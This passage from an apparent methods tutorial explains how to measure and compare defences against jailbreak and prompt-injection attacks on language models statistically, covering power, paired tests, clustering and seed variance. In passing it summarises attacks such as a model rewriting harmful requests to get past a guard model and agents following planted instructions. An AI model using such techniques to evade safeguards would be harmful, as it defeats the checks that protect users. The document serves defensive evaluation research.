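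Card and colleagues then examined GLUE, a collection of language tests that researchers used at the time to rank models. For MRPC, a GLUE task with 1,725 test items, they estimated a minimum detectable effect of 1.62 points, but papers claiming an improvement reported an average gain of only 0.63 points. For WNLI, with 147 items, the figures were 5.26 and 1.72 points. For QQP, with about 391,000 items, the minimum detectable effect was 0.11 points, which was below the average claimed gain of 0.36. They estimated that only 46% of the past comparisons they examined had adequate power.

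The models in that study are out of date, but the arithmetic still applies. Attack sets are often smaller than MRPC. AdvBench has 520 prompts, so with a discordant share of 0.10, the minimum detectable effect is about 3.9 points.

### An unpaired test on shared prompts

Some researchers run both arms on the same cases but analyse the results as if each arm had used different ones. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested six defences on six open-weight models, using 100 shared prompts for most of the comparisons. They compared ASRs with a test for two independent proportions, which they state is unpaired. One of the defences, SmoothLLM, randomly alters characters in several copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote over the responses. It raised the ASR of Phi-4 from 24% to 38% (p ≈ 0.03) and lowered the ASR of Granite 4.1 from 56% to 49% (p ≈ 0.32). Pratap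 and colleagues describe the improvement on Granite 4.1 as not statistically significant.

They do not report how many prompts changed verdict, and the second conclusion depends on that number. If SmoothLLM fixed 9 prompts on Granite and broke 2, the mid-p test gives a p-value of 0.039 and the improvement is significant. If it fixed 10 and broke 3, the p-value is 0.057. A defence that scrambles prompts at random could easily change more than 13 verdicts, so the improvement may well be noise, but the published ASRs are not enough to tell. The significance of the increase on Phi-4 depends less on the number of changed verdicts. Even if the verdicts with and without SmoothLLM were independent, which would make about 44 prompts discordant, McNemar's test would give a p-value of 0.035.

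If the verdicts on two defences agree more often than chance would produce, an unpaired test on shared cases is more likely than a paired test to miss a real difference. Chandrahas reanalysed the published scores of nine models on MMLU, a test with 14,042 questions. Because only the total scores were public, he used an unpaired test, and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking were not significant. He treats three as an upper limit because a paired test would probably leave fewer gaps non-significant. If researchers publish the verdict on every case, readers can run the paired test themselves.

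### Repeated answers to the same case

When a model samples its answers at random, the same attack can succeed in one run and fail in the next. Some discordant cases are therefore due to chance, and the team can reduce this noise by running each case several times. Miller's framework shows how much this helps.

For each case i, let x_i be the probability that the attack succeeds against a given system. Var(x) is the variance of x_i between cases. A single verdict on case i also varies around x_i, with variance x_i(1 − x_i), and the average of this over all cases is the within-case variance, σ². The total variance of a verdict is Var(x) + σ². In Miller's illustration, the x_i are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so Var(x) is 1/12 and σ² is 1/6, and two-thirds of the total variance comes from the randomness of the answers.

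If the team collects K answers per case and averages them, the variance within a case falls to σ²/K and the variance between cases stays the same. In the illustration, two answers per case reduce the total variance by a third, four by a half and six by five-ninths, and no number of answers can reduce it by more than two-thirds. The team has to calculate the standard error from the case averages, rather than treating the K answers as K separate cases.

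For a paired comparison, Miller defines

ω² = Var(x_A) + Var(x_B) − 2 Cov(x_A, x_B)

This is the variance, from case to case, of the difference between the two systems' long-run success rates. It is small when both systems find the same attacks hard to stop. The sample size is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

With one answer per case and verdicts of 0 or 1, the sum in the second pair of brackets equals ψ − δ². For the running example, this formula gives 118 cases. McNemar's formula gave 124 because it multiplies 1.96 by the standard deviation under the null hypothesis, which is slightly larger.

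In his first worked example, Miller calculates how many questions are needed to detect a difference of three points. He sets ω² to 1/9 and the within-case variances to zero, as if the evaluator knew the model's exact probability of a correct answer, and obtains 969 questions. In his second example, he fixes the number of questions at 198, keeps ω² at 1/9 and sets both within-case variances to 1/6. Raising K from 1 to 10 then lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

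The figure of 1/9 appears to be a mistake. Miller derives it from two systems whose x_i each have a variance of 1/12 and a correlation of 0.5. Their covariance is therefore 1/24, and his definition gives 1/12 + 1/12 − 2 × 1/24 = 1/12. With that value, the first example needs 727 questions, and the effects in the second are 12.9 and 6.8 points. The assumption of no variance within a case matters much more than this mistake. With one sampled answer per question and the within-case variances of the second example, detecting a three-point difference would take about 3,630 questions. Most attack experiments resemble this single-answer setup, because the judge needs a complete response and the model samples it at random.

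With a fixed number of runs, new cases always increase power more than repeated answers to the same cases, because new cases reduce both kinds of variance. The second example uses 1,980 answers per system when K is 10. If each answer had been to a different question, the minimum detectable effect would have been about 4.2 points instead of 7.5. Repetition makes sense when a team has run out of suitable cases or when writing a new case takes much more work than rerunning an old one.

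The variances have to come from earlier data with several answers per case. Two runs of the same system are enough for a quick estimate of σ², because they will disagree on a share of cases equal to 2σ². If two runs of defence A disagree on 8% of cases, σ_A² is 0.04. If σ_B² is also 0.04, ω² in the running example is 0.15 − 0.08 = 0.07. Five answers per case would then reduce the sample from 118 cases to 68, but increase the number of attack runs per defence from 118 to 340.

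Miller advises against setting the model's temperature to zero to remove the variance within a case, unless the evaluator wants to study the model at that temperature. In one of his examples, with true-or-false questions and x_i spread evenly between 0 and 1, a temperature of zero turns every x_i into 0 or 1. This removes the variance within a case but triples the variance between cases from 1/12 to 1/4, so the total is no lower. The change can also shift the average score. When the x_i are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, the average rises from 67% to 75%.

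Neither repeated answers nor extra cases cover the variation between checkpoints trained with different seeds, which all these formulas leave out.

### Several variants of one request

Several wordings or translations of one request form a cluster, as do prompts from one template. McNemar's test and the formulas above do not account for clusters, so they give p-values and sample sizes that are too small.

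Miller measured the effect on three language tests by calculating standard errors with and without an allowance for clusters.

| Test | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (several questions per passage) | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM (one question in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
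| RACE-H (several questions per passage) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

On DROP, an evaluator who ignored the clusters would report a standard error about a third of the correct value, because the 9,622 questions give only as much information as about 1,030 independent ones. On RACE-H, ignoring the clusters hardly changes the standard error, so the number of questions per cluster is not enough to predict how much clustering matters.

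For a paired comparison, let d be a case's verdict under defence A minus its verdict under defence B. The clustered standard error is

SE = (1/n) × √( Σ over clusters of [Σ over cases in the cluster of (d − mean d)]² )

The team adds up the deviations within each cluster before squaring them. If the deviations in a cluster are unrelated, they largely cancel, and the standard error is close to the ordinary one. If each request has four variants and all four always give the same difference, the standard error is twice the ordinary one, the same as if the team had run only one variant of each request.

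The design effect here depends on the correlation between differences within a request, which can be much lower than the correlation between verdicts. When every variant of a request gets past both defences, the differences are all zero, and pairing has removed what the variants had in common. The differences remain correlated when one defence stops every variant of a request that the other lets through, for instance because its training data included that kind of request. Suppose the correlation is 0.5 and each request has four variants. The design effect is then 1 + 3 × 0.5, or 2.5, and the 124 cases of the running example become 310, or about 78 requests. A pilot to estimate this correlation should draw complete clusters, as Miller advises, because a random selection of single cases would contain few variants of the same request.

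## What a random seed changes and why more test cases cannot replace more seeds

With 100 shared test cases, the 95% confidence interval for defence B's advantage was 2.4 to 17.6 percentage points. The interval reflects variation across test cases but not across training seeds, because all 100 cases tested the same two checkpoints.

### Four kinds of seed

A training seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples and the starting values of any new weights. In adversarial training it can also affect which attacks the model trains on. A defence that involves no training, such as a protective prompt, has no training seed.

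An attack-search seed fixes the random choices of an attack that looks for a working prompt by trial and error. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) used a search that recombines stock sentences at random over 30 generations, and ran it with three different seeds against each of seven safeguards. *The Great Pretender* (2026), which studies chance in attacks on chatbots, uses five seeds for each of its four attacks.

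A sampling seed determines the model's random choice of words. Changing the seed can greatly affect AI agents that take many steps, because a small early difference can lead to a very different outcome, as *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) points out. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) finds that when an agent reasons before it acts, the decision to follow an attacker's planted instruction forms during the reasoning, not when the agent reads the instruction. The paper concludes that tests of such agents require repeated runs.

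A test-software seed fixes incidental details of the program that runs the test, such as the order in which it lists an agent's tools. Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, show that this order alone can decide whether an attack succeeds. They support repeating runs and reporting the variance, and cite *Attack Success Rate Is Not a Number* (Pathade, Pawar and Patil, 2026) among the works that recommend this. But they add that rerunning a test never varies choices fixed in the code, such as sorting the tools by name.

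### When a seed has to be sampled

The claim determines which seeds to draw again. A company choosing between two released checkpoints will use exactly those checkpoints, so it does not need to retrain either model. It should still draw new sampling seeds, because each user will get a freshly sampled answer. Only a claim about the training recipes requires new training seeds.

Whether a team needs several attack-search seeds also depends on what it wants to know. A team testing whether a defence stops 100 prompts already in circulation has no search to repeat, because the prompts are fixed. To learn how the defence would fare against someone who runs the search again, the team has to run the search several times, because each run finds different prompts.

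Claims about a defence rarely concern the order of a tool list, so the team should vary the order and average the results. Bounite and Iklassov make an exception for claims about a deployed product that always lists its tools in the same order, since the order is then part of the system under test.

Fixing the random seed makes an experiment repeatable, but it does not remove the seed's effect. Every repeat gives the result for that one seed, so researchers cannot see how much the result would change with another.

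### Noise that remains when every seed is fixed

At a temperature of zero, a model should give the same answer to the same prompt every time. Alotaibi and Ahmed reran 700 prompts at this setting, and 6.3% of the responses differed from the originals. The differing pairs matched for a median of 448 characters before diverging. They trace the differences to the software processing prompts in batches. The make-up of a batch slightly changes the rounding in the arithmetic, which can change the word the model picks when two are almost equally likely.

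How much results vary between identical runs depends on the task. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, ran three hosted models ten times each at temperature zero on 150 tasks that require a correctly written software call. Only 0.7% to 2.7% of the tasks changed outcome over the ten runs. The difference between the scores of two runs had a standard deviation of 0.28 to 1.1 points, and Chen and colleagues conclude that further identical reruns would add little precision. Bounite and Iklassov found much more variation when they attacked agents running on hosted models. Two identical runs gave different verdicts on 13.8% of cases for Gemini 3.8 Flash and on 8.1% for Gemini 4 Argon.

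Chen and colleagues also report that harmless rewording of the prompts produced standard deviations 11 to 58 times as large as those from reruns. However, the rewording figures are for single verdicts, while the rerun figures are for scores averaged over 150 tasks, and averaging alone makes a standard deviation about 12 times smaller. Their appendix also gives rerun figures for single verdicts, which reduce the ratio to between about 1 and 4.5.

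A team can measure this noise by comparing a system with itself. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls this a null test. The true difference is zero, so any measured difference is noise. *DecoyCount* (2026), which evaluates how models count in visual tasks, ran every model three times in each condition and found a standard deviation of 0.70 points between runs. It treats two single runs as different only if their scores differ by more than 1.96 × 0.70 × √2, or about 1.9 points. The true gap has to be 2.80 × 0.70 × √2, or about 2.8 points, for this comparison to have a power of 0.8.

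Reruns of a checkpoint cannot reveal the effect of its training seed, because every rerun uses the same trained weights.

### The variance of the estimated difference

Suppose the team trains S checkpoints with each recipe and runs all of them on the same n cases. For the checkpoint that recipe A produces under seed s, the verdict on case i is the sum of three parts:

verdict = a_i + u_s + e_si

Here a_i is the probability that attack i succeeds against models trained with recipe A, averaged over all training seeds. The seed effect u_s is this checkpoint's ASR over the whole pool of cases minus the recipe's average, and it is the same for every case. The leftover noise e_si includes the randomness of the sampled answer and any weakness or strength of this checkpoint against this attack in particular.

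The verdicts for recipe B have the same structure, with b_i in place of a_i. The team averages the nS verdicts in each arm and subtracts one average from the other. If the parts are independent, their variances add:

Var(difference) = ω²/n + 2σ_s²/S + 2σ_e²/(nS)

- **ω²** is, as in Miller's formula, the variance from case to case of the difference between the defences, here a_i − b_i. More seeds do not reduce this term, because every checkpoint faces the same n cases.
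- **σ_s²** is the seed variance, the variance of u_s. Averaging over S checkpoints divides it by S, and the factor of 2 accounts for the two arms. The number of cases does not appear, because every verdict on a checkpoint contains the same u_s and averaging over cases leaves it unchanged.
- **σ_e²** is the variance of the leftover noise. Each arm contains nS separate draws of it, so both cases and seeds reduce it.

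The formula assumes that the two recipes have equal seed variances and equal leftover noise. If the seed variances differ, their sum replaces 2σ_s². The formula also assumes that the leftover noise is independent between cases. If a checkpoint happens to be weak against a whole family of similar attacks, n should be the number of families instead of the number of prompts.

The running example uses the earlier values of 0.07 for ω² and 0.04 for σ_e². We assume that σ_s is 3 percentage points, or 0.03, but a real team would have to measure its own value. With one checkpoint per recipe and 100 cases, the variance is 0.0007 + 0.0018 + 0.0008, or 0.0033. The standard error is 5.7 points, compared with 3.9 when the comparison covered only the two specific checkpoints. The interval for the advantage of recipe B then runs from −1.3 to 21.3 points, which includes zero.

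As n grows, ω²/n and 2σ_e²/(nS) shrink towards zero, but 2σ_s²/S stays the same. With three seeds per recipe, that last term equals 2 × 0.0009/3, or 0.0006, so the standard error cannot fall below its square root, 2.4 points, however many cases the team adds. The table gives the standard error in percentage points for different numbers of seeds and cases.

| Seeds per recipe | 100 cases | 400 cases | 1,000 cases | 10,000 cases | Unlimited cases |
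|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7 | 4.7 | 4.4 | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.3 |

With three seeds per recipe, increasing the number of cases from 400 to 10,000 lowers the standard error from 2.9 to 2.5 points. Training two more checkpoints per recipe instead, with the same 400 cases, lowers it to 2.4 points. Detecting a ten-point difference with a power of 0.8 requires a standard error of about 3.6 points, which no number of cases can achieve with a single seed per recipe.

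More seeds cannot replace test cases either. With 100 cases, the standard error stays above √(0.07/100), or 2.6 percentage points, even if the team trains hundreds of checkpoints.

The number of seeds a team needs depends heavily on σ_s. If σ_s were 1 point instead of 3, the lower limit with three seeds would be 0.8 points, and the number of cases would usually matter more. If σ_s were 5 points, the limit would be 4.1 points.

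### Seeds that affect every case and seeds that affect one

A seed contributes to σ_s² only if it shifts the results of many cases in the same direction. A training seed can do this because every attack runs against the same checkpoint. An attack-search seed can do it if the search produces a single piece of text that the team adds to every request, since a lucky find then raises the ASR across the whole set. If the team runs a separate search for each case, with its own seed, good and bad luck largely cancel across cases and the variation belongs to σ_e².

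Alotaibi and Ahmed used a separate seed for each request, safeguard and repetition. In one of their experiments, a language model rewrote harmful requests to get them past a guard model, which checks requests and responses. The rewriting model succeeded on 22, 17 and 19 of the 100 requests in three runs, a standard deviation of 2.5 points. At this success rate, chance variation that is independent for each request could produce a standard deviation of up to 3.9 points. The results therefore show no sign of a shift common to a whole run, but three runs are too few to rule one out.

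Bounite and Iklassov derive a formula for noise that is independent between cases. If two runs disagree on a share D of the n cases, the average ASR over K runs has a standard deviation of √(D/(2nK)). For the 13.8% disagreement on 400 cases, the standard deviation of a single run is 1.3 points. They warn that the formula fails when one seed controls the whole run, because the verdicts then no longer vary independently. A training seed does control the whole run, so a low disagreement rate between reruns of one checkpoint is not evidence that σ_s is small.

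### Estimating the seed variance

To estimate σ_s, the team trains several checkpoints with one recipe, runs them all on the same cases and calculates the variance of their ASRs. This variance also includes leftover noise, so its expected value is σ_s² + σ_e²/n, and the team subtracts an estimate of σ_e²/n to estimate σ_s². With σ_e² at 0.04 and 100 cases, the measured ASRs would have a standard deviation of 2 points even if the checkpoints had identical long-run ASRs. If σ_s is 3 points, the observed standard deviation will be about 3.6 points.

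A standard deviation estimated from three checkpoints is very rough. If the checkpoints' ASRs are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.52 to 6.3 times the observed value, so an observed standard deviation of 3 points is compatible with a true value anywhere from 1.6 to 19 points.

Pooling variances from several systems gives a more precise estimate of the variation between seeds. *DecoyCount* ran 18 combinations of model and condition three times each and pooled the variances. Its standard deviation was 0.70 points, with an interval of only 0.57 to 0.91 by the same calculation. A team that compares several defences can also pool their seed variances, provided that the defences vary about equally from seed to seed. This assumption can fail, as in *DecoyCount*, where some models and conditions were noisier than others.

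### Treating every verdict as independent

Suppose the team trains three checkpoints per recipe, runs them on 400 shared cases, and analyses the resulting 1,200 pairs of verdicts as independent. The variance of a single paired difference is 0.07 + 0.08 + 0.0018, or about 0.152, so this analysis gives a standard error of √(0.152/1,200), or 1.1 points. The correct standard error is 2.9 points. The confidence interval therefore extends only 2.2 points on either side of the estimate, when it should extend 5.7.

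If the recipes were equally good, the test would give a significant difference about 45% of the time instead of 5%. Adding test cases raises this false alarm rate, because the calculated standard error keeps shrinking while the real one approaches 2.4 points. With 10,000 cases, it would be about 86%.

Statisticians call the mistake of treating these 1,200 pairs as independent pseudo-replication. The pairs come from only three checkpoints per recipe, and each checkpoint's seed effect is shared by a third of the verdicts in its arm.

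Averaging each case's verdicts over the three checkpoints and calculating the standard error from the 400 averages corrects only part of the problem. This method was right for repeated answers from one checkpoint, but here it gives 1.6 points, still far below 2.9. The seed effects shift all 400 averages by the same amount, so they do not add to the spread between them. To see the seed effects, the team has to compare the ASRs of different checkpoints.

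Counting several wordings of one request as separate cases is also pseudo-replication. Kaplan, who asks each of 30 questions in six wordings, avoids it by resampling whole questions. He cites a 2026 paper by Messing that found that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

Alotaibi and Ahmed pool their three repetitions when they test for differences. One of their safeguards, which works like SmoothLLM, lowered the attack success rate against Vicuna-7B from 74% to 65%. In the 300 pairs of verdicts (100 requests, each repeated three times), 43 attacks succeeded only without the safeguard and 15 only with it, and McNemar's test gave a p-value of 0.0003.

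Pooling is reasonable for a claim about these 100 requests, because every search had its own seed, but each request should count only once when the claim is about new requests. In the worst case, the three differences for each request are perfectly correlated, and the data carry only as much information as 100 pairs. The test statistic then falls from 3.7 to 2.1 and the p-value rises to about 0.03, so the safeguard's benefit on new requests is still significant.

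Other results in the paper are more fragile. Alotaibi and Ahmed measure the ASR against several stacks of safeguards and compare it with a prediction based on testing each safeguard separately. For one stack of two safeguards, the pooled p-value is 0.0375, but a correlation of only about 0.07 between the differences for the same request would raise it above 0.05.

They pool the differences to avoid running three tests and reporting the smallest p-value. Averaging the three differences for each request and running one test on the 100 averages would also avoid this problem, and would account for the correlation between differences from the same request.

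### A conclusion that changed with the third run

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested whether different safeguards fail on the same requests. If they do, stacking them gives less protection than their separate success rates suggest. For each pair of safeguards, they correlated the two lists of successful attacks. Some correlation is inevitable, because some requests are easier to get through than others. As a baseline, they ran the same attack twice against the undefended model and correlated those two lists. A pair of safeguards shows a shared weakness only if its correlation is clearly higher than the baseline.

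On Llama-2-7b-chat, the first two runs correlated at 0.504, which served as the baseline. None of the 21 pairs of safeguards exceeded it, which agreed with the result on Vicuna-7B. A third run correlated with the first two at only 0.237 and 0.171, which lowered the average baseline to 0.304. Eight pairs then exceeded it, one by 0.211. Alotaibi and Ahmed call the two-run result false and conclude that the comparison cannot answer the question on this model.

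The three baseline runs on Vicuna-7B were closer together, at 0.658, 0.637 and 0.564. Five pairs of safeguards scored above one of these baselines, and none scored above the other two. The five exceeded it by at most 0.026, which is small compared with the spread of the baselines.

The difference between the models comes mainly from the number of successful attacks. The attack succeeded on about 74 of 100 requests against Vicuna-7B, but on only about 15 against Llama-2. If two runs each have exactly 15 successes, each additional request on which both succeed raises their correlation by 0.08. The gap between 0.504 and 0.171 therefore corresponds to about four requests. The judge contributed little to the disagreement between runs. On Vicuna-7B, two gradings of the same responses correlated at 0.926 on average, compared with 0.620 for separate runs of the attack.

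Each request had its own search seed, so either more requests or more runs would have made the baseline here more stable. The two runs gave only one baseline, so the data could not show how uncertain it was. Similarly, a team with one checkpoint per recipe cannot estimate σ_s from its data, and extra test cases would not help.

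## Significance tests and sample size with three to ten seeds

A team that has trained several checkpoints with each recipe can account for seed variance when it compares the recipes. It reduces each run to one number, its ASR over all the test cases, and treats that number as a single observation. Three checkpoints per recipe then give three observations per arm, however many verdicts each run produces. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026), a tutorial for student researchers in engineering and computer science, recommends this as the safe default.

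### Welch's t-test

Suppose the three checkpoints from recipe A have ASRs of 36%, 40% and 44% on 400 shared cases, and the three from recipe B have 28%, 30% and 32%. The means are 40% and 30%, and the standard deviations are 4 and 2 percentage points. With S runs in each arm, Welch's t-test divides the difference between the means by its estimated standard error:

t = (mean_A − mean_B) / √(s_A²/S + s_B²/S)

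Here the standard error is √(16/3 + 4/3), or 2.58 points, and t is 3.87. A normal curve would give a p-value of about 0.0001.

The normal curve is wrong here because the standard error is itself an estimate from only six numbers. If three checkpoints happen to have similar ASRs, the estimate is too small and t is too large, even when the recipes are equally good. Student's t distribution allows for this by having heavier tails than the normal curve. How heavy they are depends on the degrees of freedom, roughly the number of independent pieces of information behind the estimated standard deviations. For two arms of equal size, Welch's formula is

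ν = (S − 1) × (s_A² + s_B²)² / (s_A⁴ + s_B⁴)

In the example, ν is 2.9, so t must exceed a critical value of 3.22, instead of 1.96, to be significant at the 0.05 level. The p-value is about 0.03, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.7 to 18.3 points.

The ordinary two-sample t-test assumes that both recipes have the same variance across seeds. When each recipe has the same number of seeds, S, it gives the same t as Welch's test, but it always has 2(S − 1) degrees of freedom. Here that is 4, which gives a p-value of 0.018. The usual reason for preferring Welch's test is that two defences may well vary by different amounts from seed to seed.

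### The smallest difference that a few seeds can detect

With few seeds, the difference between two defences must be larger to be significant, for two reasons. The standard error of the difference is √(2/S) times the standard deviation between runs, where S is the number of seeds per defence, so it grows as S shrinks. The critical value also grows, because fewer runs give a less precise estimate of the standard deviation.

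To calculate power, the team needs the distribution of t when the recipes really differ. This is the noncentral t distribution, which depends on the degrees of freedom and on the true difference divided by the true standard error. In the earlier sections, the true difference had to be 2.80 standard errors for a power of 0.8. With three seeds per arm, it has to be 3.76 standard errors under the noncentral t distribution.

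The table gives the results for the ordinary two-sided t-test, assuming normally distributed ASRs with the same standard deviation in both arms. The last column uses the running example with 400 cases, where a seed effect of 3 points and leftover noise of 1 point give a standard deviation between runs of √(3² + 1²), or about 3.2 points.

| Seeds per arm | Critical value | Difference needed, in standard errors | Detectable difference, in standard deviations between runs | Detectable difference, in points |
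|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.78 | 3.76 | 3.07 | 9.7 |
| 4 | 2.45 | 3.37 | 2.38 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 2.31 | 3.20 | 2.02 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 2.10 | 2.96 | 1.32 | 4.2 |
| 20 | 2.02 | 2.87 | 0.91 | 2.9 |

Going from three seeds to five reduces the detectable difference by about a third. Under the normal approximation, which requires 2.80 standard errors at both sample sizes, the reduction would be only 23%, because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of seeds.

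With three seeds, Welch's test needs a still larger difference. Its degrees of freedom range from 2 to 4, depending on the ratio of the two sample variances. Averaging the power over that range gives a detectable difference of about 3.5 standard deviations instead of 3.07.

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, used simulation to measure the power of significance tests with few seeds. They drew 10,000 pairs of samples for each setting and counted how often each test found a significant difference. For a true difference of two standard deviations, the power with three seeds was 0.47 for the t-test and 0.37 for Welch's test. With five seeds it was 0.79 and 0.77, and with ten it was 0.99 for both. For a true difference of one standard deviation, the power with ten seeds was about 0.55.

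Colas and colleagues recommend about 100 seeds per arm to detect a difference of half a standard deviation, 20 for one standard deviation, and 5 to 10 for two. They simulated only a few sample sizes, so these figures are coarse. Calculating with the noncentral t distribution gives 64, 17 and 6. Colas and colleagues are too optimistic about one real comparison. They ran two algorithms 192 times each, found that the means differed by 0.93 standard deviations, and concluded that 10 to 15 seeds would be enough. If the scores are normally distributed, the t-test needs 20 seeds per arm to detect a difference of that size, and its power with 15 is about 0.69.

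All these figures assume that ASRs are roughly normally distributed between checkpoints, which can't be checked from three values. In the 2019 simulations, the false alarm rate of both t-tests rose to about 10% when one of the distributions was skewed, and more data did not fix this. ASRs close to zero are likely to be skewed because they have more room to rise than to fall. Colas and colleagues suggest a stricter significance level, such as 0.01, when in doubt. For the ordinary t-test, this raises the detectable difference from 3.1 to 4.8 standard deviations with three seeds per arm, and from 1.3 to 1.7 with ten.

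Pooling the variances of several defences recovers some power if the variances are similar. Five defences with three seeds each give 10 degrees of freedom instead of 4, and the detectable difference between any two of them falls from 3.07 to 2.54 standard deviations. However, correcting for the ten possible comparisons would reduce power by more than pooling increases it.

The spread between runs does not include ω²/n, the case-to-case term from the variance formula. For a claim about new cases, the team has to add this term to the squared standard error. In the running example with three seeds, this raises the standard error from 2.6 to 2.9 points.

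### Choosing the number of seeds from a pilot

Seed-count calculations of this kind came into machine learning from reinforcement learning, where results vary widely between training runs. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained one algorithm ten times, changing only the seed. They split the runs at random into two groups of five and plotted each group's average score during training. The two curves looked like the results of different algorithms, and a t-test gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016. Both figures are averages over the whole training curve, so they do not describe a single test. A single test with five runs per group and that value of t would have given a p-value of about 0.00002. The example shows how misleading five runs can be, but not how often this happens.

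Henderson and colleagues also listed the number of runs behind the results in seven earlier papers. None reported more than nine, most reported three or five, and two papers reported only their best runs.

The false alarm described at the start, with a p-value of 0.031, came from a similar demonstration in which Colas and colleagues compared a program with itself. To estimate how often this happens, they repeatedly drew two random groups from 42 runs of one algorithm and compared the groups. With five runs per group, Welch's test gave a false alarm slightly more than 5% of the time, and a bootstrap interval about 10%. Welch's test was therefore close to its nominal 5% rate, even though the scores did not look normally distributed.

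Their main contribution was a procedure for choosing the number of seeds. They demonstrated it on two variants of an algorithm that learns to control a simulated running robot. They ran a pilot with five seeds per variant. The mean scores were 3,523 and 4,905, a difference of 1,382, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990. Welch's test gave a p-value of 0.1. They then calculated the power for different numbers of seeds, assuming that the observed difference and standard deviations were the true ones. The power was 0.49 with five seeds and 0.81 with ten. Finally, they compared the variants over ten seeds each and obtained a p-value of 0.0037.

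These power figures are for a one-sided test. With the same difference and standard deviations, a two-sided test has a power of about 0.36 with five seeds and 0.69 with ten, and it needs 13 seeds to reach 0.8.

The weak point of the procedure is the standard deviation from the pilot. In an example from Colas and colleagues, the true difference is 0.9 standard deviations, and their one-sided calculation requires 17 seeds per arm. If the pilot understates both standard deviations by 40%, the same calculation gives 7, and the real power is about 0.48 instead of the intended 0.8. With five pilot seeds per arm, the pooled standard deviation comes out that low in about 6% of pilots, and smaller errors are much more common. Colas and colleagues advise running at least 20 seeds in the pilot and then using more seeds than the calculation gives. A pilot of that size is larger than most published experiments,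 so it is realistic only when training takes little compute. Otherwise the team can calculate the number of seeds for a range of plausible standard deviations and plan for a standard deviation towards the upper end.

The pilot difference is as uncertain as the standard deviation, so a team should plan around the smallest difference that would matter to it rather than the difference five seeds happened to produce.

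Krishnamachari recommends a pilot of about ten seeds and gives a shortcut for matched designs, in which each seed yields one difference between the two systems. If Δ is the smallest difference of interest and s the standard deviation of the differences, the number of seeds is about 8/(Δ/s)². The shortcut uses the normal curve, so it fails in exactly the range where most teams work. For a difference of 1.5 standard deviations it gives four seeds, with which the paired t-test has a power of only about 0.53. The test needs six. The error becomes unimportant above about 20 seeds. (A figure in the same tutorial puts the requirement for a difference of 0.2 standard deviations at nearly 80 seeds, but the shortcut gives 200, which is correct.)

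### Randomisation tests

A randomisation test does not assume normality. Its null hypothesis is that the choice of defence has no effect on the ASR of a run, so the labels A and B are interchangeable. The team tries every way of assigning the labels to the runs and calculates the difference between the means each time. The p-value is the share of assignments that give a difference at least as large as the observed one in absolute value.

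In the example with ASRs of 36%, 40% and 44% against 28%, 30% and 32%, there are 20 ways to choose which three runs carry the label A. Only the observed assignment and its mirror image give a difference of ten points, so the p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. Three seeds per arm can never give a lower value in this test, even if recipe A had scored 90% in all three runs and recipe B 0%. Welch's test gave 0.03 for the same data only because it assumes a normal distribution.

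The sign-flip test is the version for matched runs, in which the team runs both defences with each seed and takes the difference within each pair. If neither defence is better and the differences are distributed symmetrically around zero, each difference is as likely to be positive as negative. The team therefore tries every combination of signs, and the p-value is the fraction of combinations whose total is at least as far from zero as the observed total. With S pairs there are 2^S combinations, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/2^S.

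| Seeds per arm | Smallest p-value, separate seeds | Smallest p-value, matched seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.029 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.0079 | 0.0625 |
| 6 | 0.0022 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 0.00016 | 0.0078 |

At the 0.05 level, a randomisation test needs at least four seeds per arm, and a sign-flip test needs at least six pairs. With these minimum sample sizes, the randomisation test is significant only if every ASR in one arm is below every ASR in the other, and the sign-flip test only if every difference has the same sign. Correcting for multiple comparisons raises the minimums. A team that makes six comparisons between defences with the Holm–Bonferroni method needs at least one p-value below 0.0083 before any comparison is significant, which requires at least five seeds per arm for the randomisation test or eight pairs for the sign-flip test.

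Colas and colleagues warn against using permutation tests (also called randomisation tests) with fewer than ten seeds, because theirs produced too many false alarms in small samples. The fault is probably in their implementation. They report a power of 0.59 with three seeds per arm and a true difference of two standard deviations, but the power at the 0.05 level should be zero, because a correctly calculated p-value cannot fall below 0.10 with so few seeds. Their program may have left the observed assignment out of the count. A correct randomisation test keeps its false alarm rate at or below 5% with any number of seeds, as long as the null hypothesis is that the defences are interchangeable. Defences with the same average ASR but different variances across seeds are not interchangeable, so the guarantee does not hold for them.

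### When matching seeds helps

Matching seeds helps only if a seed that gives a higher ASR than average for one defence also tends to do so for the other. Matching halves the degrees of freedom, from 2(S − 1) to S − 1, and the correlation between the matched ASRs has to offset this loss. At a power of 0.8, the paired t-test can detect a smaller difference than the unpaired one only if the correlation exceeds about 0.56 with three seeds, 0.28 with five and 0.12 with ten.

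Two training recipes given the same seed may still produce uncorrelated results. Krishnamachari points out that two simulation programs that draw random numbers at different rates soon get out of step, after which the shared seed gives them unrelated values. Similarly, an adversarial training recipe that draws random numbers to generate attacks would receive its training examples in a different order from the other recipe. The remedy is to generate shared choices, such as the order of the examples, only once, and to draw the random numbers specific to one recipe from a separate stream.

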